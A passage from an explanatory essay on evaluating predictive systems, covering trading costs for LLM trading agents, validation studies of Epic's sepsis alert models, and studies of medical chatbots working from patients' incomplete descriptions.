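The models are also hard to rank, because two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

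### Costs and the agent's own orders

Trading costs can wipe out a small advantage. Nguyen and Pham estimate that buying and later selling a share costs 10 to 20 basis points, which adds up to 25 to 50 percentage points a year for agents that trade daily. That total corresponds to replacing the whole portfolio every trading day, about 250 times a year. An agent that replaced a tenth of it each day would lose 2.5 to 5 points. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year test of TradingAgents on five stocks in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines predicted the next day's returns very slightly, but the top-rated stocks changed so quickly that a cost of 2.7 basis points per trade would cancel the gain.

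Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found that only 47 of 80 studies reported trading costs. Nguyen and Pham count StockBench among the few systems that model these costs, but Chen and colleagues, in the StockBench paper, list the absence of costs as a limitation.

A simulator also has to decide what price each order gets. In StockBench, an agent sees the opening price and then trades at that price, although a real market would have moved by the time the model replied. Wang's simulator waits until the next day's open and charges 5 basis points plus a tenth of the overnight price change. It then adds an estimate of how far the order itself moves the price:

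price impact = daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume).

For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 0.01% of the day's volume costs an extra 2 basis points, while an order for 1% costs an extra 20. A strategy that works with $100,000 may therefore fail with $100 million.

The formula charges the agent for its order, but the recorded prices that follow don't react to it, just as past house sales contained no reaction to Zillow's offers. In a real market, other traders might notice a large purchase and raise their prices before the agent had finished buying. Live arenas that use imaginary money have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues assume that their agents' trades would barely affect prices, which is reasonable for a small order in Nvidia shares but less safe for a bet on Polymarket.

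The assumption that an agent's trades don't move the price becomes harder to defend when many people use similar agents. On 10 October 2025, as share prices fell sharply, most of Yu and colleagues' agents moved money into cash. Three days later, most of them abruptly switched from "no" to "yes" on a Polymarket contract about a ceasefire in Ukraine. In the arena, each agent got the same price as if it had traded alone, but with real money and thousands of users, those orders would have reached the market together and pushed the price against the agents placing them.

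## Hospital sepsis alarms

When a doctor suspects a serious infection and orders a blood test, the order goes into the patient's record, and sepsis software that reads the record may then report a higher risk. Anyone testing that software has to separate what it predicted from what the doctor had already noticed.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that stops organs from working properly. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, but at first sepsis is easy to confuse with other conditions. Many hospitals have screened for it with a checklist called SIRS, which covers temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals. Its *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* points out that patients can meet the SIRS criteria for many reasons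 other than sepsis, including being in labour. Epic built a predictive model to find more true cases with fewer alerts.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018, uses a patient's personal details, long-term illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Epic suggests that hospitals send an alert when the score reaches a threshold between 5 and 8.

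### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's material for customers. The following results are for a threshold of 6, which Michigan used.

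| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of the cases, so the alerts were better than chance but not by much. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that if staff reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would assess 109 patients for each case.

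An alarm is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours of sepsis onset. They made up 7% of all the sepsis patients. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, mistakenly describes them as 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. Of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model did not flag, 60% received antibiotics in time, so about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of the roughly 870 patients treated late, or 21%.

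Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence, arguing that the model would probably have identified them in real use. Identifying them could have helped, but staff would have had to deal with 38 flagged stays for each one. The count also doesn't show how many alerts came early enough to change treatment.

### Definitions and thresholds

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from different definitions of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong's team instead counted patients who met the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or who had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two SIRS signs and one sign of organ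 failure within six hours.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were imprecise because hospitals and departments bill differently. He also objected to the onset time. Epic had trained its model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it, and clinicians miss some cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested how the definition of sepsis affects a model's measured performance. They scored a newer version of Epic's model three times on the same 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States.

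| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

For the same patients, the number of cases more than doubles from one definition to another. Dutta and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Cull and others that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model. So Epic's figures may well have been accurate for the outcome it chose, but a hospital that wants to treat sepsis sooner needs the figure for a different outcome.

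Epic also objected that the threshold of 6 was low. It told Jercich that 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher value would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. But 6 is within Epic's suggested range, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The threshold also does not affect the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients.

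Raising the threshold can also delay alerts. In a study described by EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds.

### Orders that raise the score

A hypothetical patient shows how a late alert can pass for an early one.

1. At 09:00 the patient has a fever, and the model gives a score of 3.
2. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis. She orders antibiotics, a blood culture to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen.
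3. At 10:15 the model reads the updated record. The score rises to 7 and triggers an alert.
4. At 10:50 laboratory results show that an organ is failing, and the patient now meets the clinical criteria for sepsis.

A tester who counts every score before 10:50 will credit the model with 35 minutes' warning, even though the alert added nothing to what the doctor already knew. If the tester stops at 10:00 instead, the case counts as a miss.

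In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They applied several cut-off times and, for each one, took the highest prediction score in each stay before that time.

| Scores that count | AUC | Predictive value at a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
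| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before the order for fluids | 0.61 | 8% |
| Before the order for a blood culture | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before the first of any of these orders, including lactate and antibiotics | 0.47 | 5% |

With the strictest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, almost exactly the share among all patients, so staff could have done as well by choosing patients at random. Sensitivity was 20%, down from 79% with all scores. The cut-off matters so much because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

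In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said she and her colleagues suspected that some of the model's health data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". The results support this suspicion, but the method may exaggerate the drop in AUC. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, enough time for about 15 scores, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, enough for about 258. The longer stays gave patients without sepsis more chances of a high score, which lowers the AUC and may help explain why it fell below 0.5.

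Tests elsewhere also found that alerts came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes. Within a six-hour window, the alert's sensitivity was 14.7%.

In reply to the 2024 study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. An alert that comes after a doctor has ordered the first test could still help if it prompts staff to give antibiotics faster. But Dutta and colleagues consider the mortality result open to serious bias. It comes from a before-and-after comparison that used billing codes to identify sepsis. Staff who are more alert to sepsis may record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment did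 not improve.

### Why hospitals got different results

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The original model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's results from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had the lowest AUCs, 0.54 and 0.56.

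A higher rate of sepsis doesn't lower the AUC by itself, so the patients must have differed in some other way. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish in sicker patients. Someone being treated for cancer, for example, may have abnormal blood counts and a fast heartbeat without an infection. If so, the model works best in hospitals with healthier patients.

However, the sepsis rate is a poor predictor of the AUC at most of these hospitals. The correlation is about −0.8 across all nine, but about −0.2 without the two worst hospitals. One hospital had an AUC of 0.60 with a sepsis rate of 6.5%, while another had an AUC of 0.70 despite a higher rate of 8.2%.

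Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies and estimated an average AUC of 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The Michigan studies cover overlapping dates, so the average probably counts many of the same stays twice. AUC also varied enough between hospitals that the average is a poor guide to performance at any one of them.

The review also covers other Epic tools. A model that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year had an average AUC of 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic had reported. But a patient deterioration index scored 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients.

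### Epic's second version

Epic released that model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each health system trains the model on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

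| Health system | AUC before sepsis | AUC before clinicians' first order | Threshold | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The second version of the model did better than the first at every site. The first version ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

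These AUCs are not comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, though, because that figure covered only patients admitted to hospital. The newer tests also include people who visit an emergency department and go home, most of whom are easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Such visits made up 68% of the encounters in Dutta and colleagues' study. The AUC in that study was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning would often matter most.

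The second column of AUCs is the most encouraging result, because cutting off the scores at the clinician's first order lowered the AUC by no more than 0.03. Dutta and colleagues similarly report no significant loss before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their evidence is weaker. In their version of Sepsis-3, sepsis starts at the first culture or antibiotic, so cutting off the scores at those orders removes very little. When they cut off the scores at the first lactate order instead, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The predictive value improved, which suggests that this cut-off also changed the mix of patients tested, and that change may explain part of the drop.

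Another limitation of Sepsis-3 as an outcome is that a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody treated a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as healthy and a correct alert counts as false. The model therefore scores worse for detecting the patients an alarm should help most.

Sepsis-3 may also put the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Doctors on a busy ward may be slower than doctors reading a prepared case, but a warning two hours before the Sepsis-3 onset could still be too late to help.

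Live alerts can also change the outcome they are tested against. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then looks correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a shadow run, in which the model scored live patients but clinicians never saw the scores.

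False alarms remain common. Staff in the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when each hospital visit counted once, but 0.76 when every score during the visit counted separately. The lower figure is closer to the conditions of use, because a nurse looking at a patient's current score doesn't know whether a higher one will follow.

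Each hospital needs its own validation because the right threshold varies between hospitals. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory caught the same share with a threshold of 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals at least run a model silently before they use it. They also note Epic's advice to train the second version on at least 35,000 encounters. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months, so a hospital of that size would need about three years to collect enough records of its own.

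### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University's health system developed a separate model, Sepsis Watch, which updates each patient's risk every hour, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

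These figures don't show that Sepsis Watch is a better system than Epic's original model, even though they look far better. All the encounters were in emergency departments, where most patients are easy to rule out. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier test in MetroHealth's emergency department in which Epic's second version scored 0.90 and the original 0.77. Much of Sepsis Watch's apparent advantage over the 0.63 that Epic's original model scored at Michigan could therefore come from differences between the patients.

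Differences in how sepsis was defined and when scores were counted could explain some of the remaining gap. Duke originally trained Sepsis Watch to predict sepsis defined as two SIRS signs, a blood culture order and a sign of organ failure. Under that definition, a patient doesn't count as having sepsis until a clinician suspects an infection and orders the culture. Valan and colleagues' abstract reports the AUCs without specifying the definition or which scores counted. At Michigan, changing only the cut-off time for counting scores moved the AUC of Epic's original model from 0.47 to 0.87, so a fair comparison of the two systems would need the same cut-off.

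Sepsis Watch and Epic's second version may perform similarly on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. It was 0.177 to 0.252 for Sepsis Watch and 0.24 for Epic's model at Mass General Brigham under the Sepsis-3 definition. This measure depends on how common sepsis is, so the match is only approximate. A proper comparison would run both models on the same patients, as Wong and colleagues did with Epic's two versions.

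The Summa results show that a model from a large academic centre can keep a high AUC in community hospitals, with little variation between them. The nine-hospital study of Epic's original model suggests that sepsis may be easier to predict in such hospitals, so success there doesn't guarantee success in a cancer centre.

### Missing laboratory values

A laboratory value may be missing because nobody ordered the test or because the result has not come back. A model like Epic's original one needs a number for every input, so its developers have to fill each gap, often with a normal or typical value. This can make a patient look healthier than they are. There seems to be no public account of the values Epic chose.

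The second version can handle missing values. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues filled in only one kind, assuming that a patient with no record of oxygen treatment was breathing ordinary air. A decision tree can send patients with a missing value down a separate branch, so the gap itself can affect the score. Patients often lack a lactate result because their doctor saw no reason to order the test. The doctor's judgement can therefore affect the score even if the developers remove all orders from the inputs. If the hospital later starts testing everyone's lactate on arrival, that clue disappears and the model may need retraining.

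Duke's Sepsis Watch instead uses a statistical method called a Gaussian process, which draws a smooth curve through a patient's earlier readings to estimate the values between them. It also uses relationships between measurements, so a rising heart rate can affect the temperature estimate. A neural network then processes the estimates in order. The method suits vital signs that nurses measure often, but if a patient hasn't had a test, it has to estimate the result from other measurements and from patterns in other patients.

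Sometimes no method of filling in a missing value is good enough. Epic found that the second version's scores varied too much in the first hour if the patient had no complete blood count, a basic test that includes a count of white blood cells. It advised Wong and colleagues to discard those scores, so they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

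As with ungradable eye photographs, the published sensitivity is calculated without the excluded patients. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. An alarm could have given these patients an hour's warning at most, so the exclusions matter less in practice than the lower figures suggest. But hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood, so a buyer needs to know how many of its own patients would go without a usable score.

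## Medical chatbots and what patients leave out

A sepsis model may have to work without a blood result that hasn't reached the hospital record. A chatbot that gives medical advice often has no medical record to use, so it depends on what the patient types. Patients don't always know which facts a doctor would want.

### Exam questions and patients' questions

Developers often test a language model's medical knowledge on questions from doctors' licensing exams. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one about a 46-year-old woman with double vision and painful eyes. The question describes her weight loss, hot flushes, pulse, blood pressure, enlarged thyroid and reflexes, and the test-taker must name the most likely cause of her eye trouble. These facts all point to an overactive thyroid, and none that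 matters is missing. The paper prints this question beside some from patients, including "How do I get rid of my headache?" That question leaves out the person's age, any other symptoms, and whether the headache came on over hours or seconds, so it could come from someone who only needs to drink some water or someone who needs emergency care.

The researchers put 222 such questions to four public chatbots in late 2024. Doctors judged 21.6% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude to be problematic, and 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama. Between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers were unsafe. An answer could be problematic because the chatbot failed to ask for a critical fact. When a parent asks about a fever, for example, the child's age is critical because a temperature above 38°C is an emergency in a baby under three months. Only one doctor judged the answers to each question. The questions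 also came from common web searches, and people may tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box.

Patients don't seem to tell chatbots much. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues collected 11,000 real health conversations in English from public chatbot logs. The average message was 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words, and 55% of the conversations ended after a single user message. Some of these users asked general questions that need no medical history, such as what a vasectomy is. But the paper also describes patients who asked for a diagnosis or treatment and mentioned relevant history only later.

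To write a medical exam question, someone first has to turn a patient's complaint into a case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between the complaint and the case the "preformulation gap" and argues that a chatbot can miss a warning sign or give false reassurance before it reaches the part that exams test.

### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people get medical advice from a model when they have to describe the case themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

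Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of these scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

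| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

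Participants in the control group, who worked without a model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). This implies a success rate of a little under half for the control group. The control group did not differ significantly from the others in choosing the correct course of action. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

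The study's best-known result is that the models named a correct condition about 95% of the time on their own, while people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do next, which matters more to a patient. The models alone averaged only 56.3% on that task, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted if it included one correct condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

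### Missing facts and failures of communication

The correct condition could be missed because of what participants told the model or what they took from its replies. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% when a participant described it. After the conversation, the number of participants who named a relevant condition was at most about half the number who had seen one on the screen.

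Omitted facts explain part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out some of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

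The models also mishandled facts they had. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

Sometimes it is hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages. However, only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. The other left out an important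 fact, but the advice was still poor because the remaining symptoms can indicate meningitis.

Participants had trouble picking the correct conditions from the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. More complete descriptions from patients would not necessarily fix this.

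The study therefore doesn't show how much accuracy would improve if patients left nothing out. Researchers could test this by giving some participants the model's answer to the full scenario. Any remaining errors would come from how people read and use advice. Researchers could also ask doctors to diagnose from the participants' messages alone, which would show how often the messages contained enough information for a correct diagnosis.

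Participants also had an advantage over real patients, since the scenario gave them the relevant facts. Someone at home may not have noticed a symptom or may have forgotten the name of a medicine. But people who are worried about their own health might describe it more carefully than paid volunteers describe an imaginary illness. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, says in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may talk to chatbots differently about their own health.

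### Why simulated patients failed to predict the result

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers often test one language model by having another play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use simple words and not invent symptoms.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, much better than the real participants. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point rise in the simulated score went with a ten-point rise in the human score. The slopes for the course of action were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for the other two models. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios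 and is imprecise, but all are well below 1.

The simulated patients' lack of variety is probably one reason. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. Real participants behaved in many different ways. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have withheld a fact on purpose to test the model. When GPT-4o plays the patient, it is likely to pick out much the same facts each time it reads a scenario. It may also identify the important facts regardless of its instructions about medical knowledge, and it may be better than a layperson at picking the right condition from a list.

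Exam scores did not predict the human results any better. The models were tested on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and on some topics a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded.

All three models were out of date by the time the study appeared. OpenAI, citing internal data, told CNA that current ChatGPT models are significantly better at health questions. They may well be, but better medical knowledge would not remove the problem, since the older models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own. Researchers would need a new trial with people to find out whether newer models draw out more facts or explain their answers better. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time, according to Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026).

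### Masking experiments

A cheaper way to study missing information is to take a complete case, remove one kind of information and measure how far accuracy falls. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3-70B this way on 469 written cases from medical exams and a medical journal's diagnostic quiz. These were the largest falls in accuracy:

| Information removed | Fall in diagnostic accuracy |
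|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 19.8 points |
| Imaging results | 16.6 points |
| Symptoms | 7.2 points |
| Physical examination | 7.1 points |

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients. This is compatible with the masking result, because masking measures only what one kind of information adds to all the rest. If a patient's symptoms and a blood test would each identify the disease, removing one doesn't affect the diagnosis, but removing both forces the model to guess. Exam cases often include a decisive test result, which can make the patient's account seem much less important than tests. A person at home usually has no recent test results or scans, so the model has little besides symptoms and history to go on.

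Masking also differs from what patients do because the experimenter chooses which facts to remove. Suppose a case contains ten facts, one of them decisive, and a model is right 90% of the time with that fact and 40% of the time without it.

| How facts go missing | Chance that the decisive fact is missing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter removes three at random | 30% | 75% |
| Patients rarely realise that the decisive fact matters | 80% | 50% |
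| The decisive fact frightens patients, so they nearly always mention it | 5% | 87.5% |

Random masking could therefore make a chatbot look better or worse than it would be in use. Removing a whole category has the same weakness, since few patients describe their medical history in full and leave out every symptom. A patient's silence can also be informative. Someone who doesn't mention a fever probably doesn't have a high one, but if an experimenter deletes a fever from the description of a case, the patient in that case still has it. To mask cases realistically, researchers would first need to learn what patients leave out, for instance from transcripts like those in the Oxford study.

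When a description lacks detail, a model's errors may also be more dangerous, with a larger share understating how urgently the patient needs care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, on judging urgency in written cases. The models understated the urgency in 34 of their 110 errors on cases that included objective data, and in 103 of their 197 errors on cases that gave only symptoms.

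### Questions in the middle of a task

Sometimes the missing fact is in front of the patient, who doesn't realise that the assistant can't see it. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues studied 73 patients having surgery for skin cancer (*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, 2026). While the patients waited for doctors to close their wounds, they practised a 14-step dressing routine on a mock wound, and a researcher answered their questions through a voice assistant. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 (41.9%) depended on something beyond the written procedure, such as what the patient was holding ("Is this the tape?") or had already done.

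The team later gave the recorded questions to seven language models, adding more written context each time.

| What the model received | Average share of replies with an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 68% |
| The conversation and the full procedure | 63% |
| The conversation, the procedure and a four-page care handout | 55% |

The extra text helped, but the models still couldn't know what the patient was holding, and some confirmed that an unseen object was the tape. The full procedure also caused new errors. Models given it introduced a later step too early in 35 replies that had not done so before, and corrected this error in only seven. When one patient who was washing their hands asked, "Do I do it?", the model that had kept to hand washing without the procedure also introduced the next step once it had the procedure, though nothing suggested that the patient had finished.

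These premature steps were a small part of the errors, and plainly wrong medical or procedural advice remained the most common error for six of the seven models. GPT-4o sorted the replies by type of error, but human reviewers had checked only its judgement of whether a reply contained an error. The researchers did read the replies in which the number of premature steps seemed to have changed.

Most of the models in that test were old, so Bali and colleagues repeated it with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. This time they told the models not to assume anything they couldn't see and not to move on early. The average error rate was still 47.5%.

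### Asking, deferring and describing

A chatbot could ask patients for the information it needs, but *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) cites a finding from the 2024 benchmark MediQ that directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions lowered their diagnostic accuracy. A poor question uses up a turn, and its answer may distract the model. In the Oxford transcripts, extra details similarly turned two correct answers into mixed ones.

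MedClarify, the system that Wong, Heesen and colleagues built, chooses its questions more carefully. It keeps a list of possible diagnoses with a probability p for each, and measures its uncertainty as entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Then, for each question it might ask, it estimates how much the answer would reduce H on average. If two diagnoses are equally likely, H is 1 bit. If any answer to a question would leave one diagnosis at 90% and the other at 10%, the question reduces H to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. A question that would leave both at 50% gains nothing. MedClarify also treats closely related diseases as nearly the same, so that it doesn't ask questions just to tell two kinds of pneumonia apart.

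One example patient was a 50-year-old man with an hour of severe pain low in his chest. A simpler system asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and chest wall, and wrongly diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify also asked about vomiting, alcohol and fever, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

When the researchers masked every category of information, MedClarify was right 26.9 percentage points more often than a model that answered at once. It beat the simpler questioning system by 5.7 points, so most of the gain came from asking any questions. But when they masked only the laboratory results in the journal's quiz cases, simple questioning gained less than two points over answering at once. Whether asking helps or harms may therefore depend on how much information is missing and how good the questions are, which could partly explain the disagreement with MediQ.

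These gains would probably be smaller with real people. The simulated patient that answered MedClarify's questions had access to the clinical record, including test results that someone at home wouldn't have. MedClarify also needed about nine questions per case, while most of the conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected ended after one message. Some of those users might have stayed to answer a question from the chatbot, but many would probably not have answered nine.

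Information gain also doesn't measure how dangerous a condition is. If two harmless conditions each have a probability of 49% and a deadly one has 2%, a doctor would first ask a question that settles whether the patient has the deadly one. That question gains about 0.14 bits, while one that separates the two harmless conditions can gain 0.98.

A chatbot can also defer, by declining to give a diagnosis and sending the patient to a clinician. Yang and Wu tested whether models can choose sensibly between giving a diagnosis, asking for more information and deferring. They showed three models 50 synthetic cases with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence, without saying how much was hidden. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information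 in half of the cases where it had all the evidence.

Qwen's questions were not clearly useful either. When it responded with a question, the researchers had it select one hidden fact to reveal, and compared the result with revealing a fact at random. Qwen then gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own selection and 57% of the time after a random fact. That difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the diagnoses did not reliably become more accurate. Qwen's task was also easier than a chatbot's, because it selected from a list of facts instead of generating a question.

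Letting Qwen ask or defer, rather than only decide or abstain, prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones. As with rejected eye photographs, a chatbot's accuracy on the cases it diagnoses excludes the patients it defers. Deferring is safe only if those patients can see a doctor soon enough.

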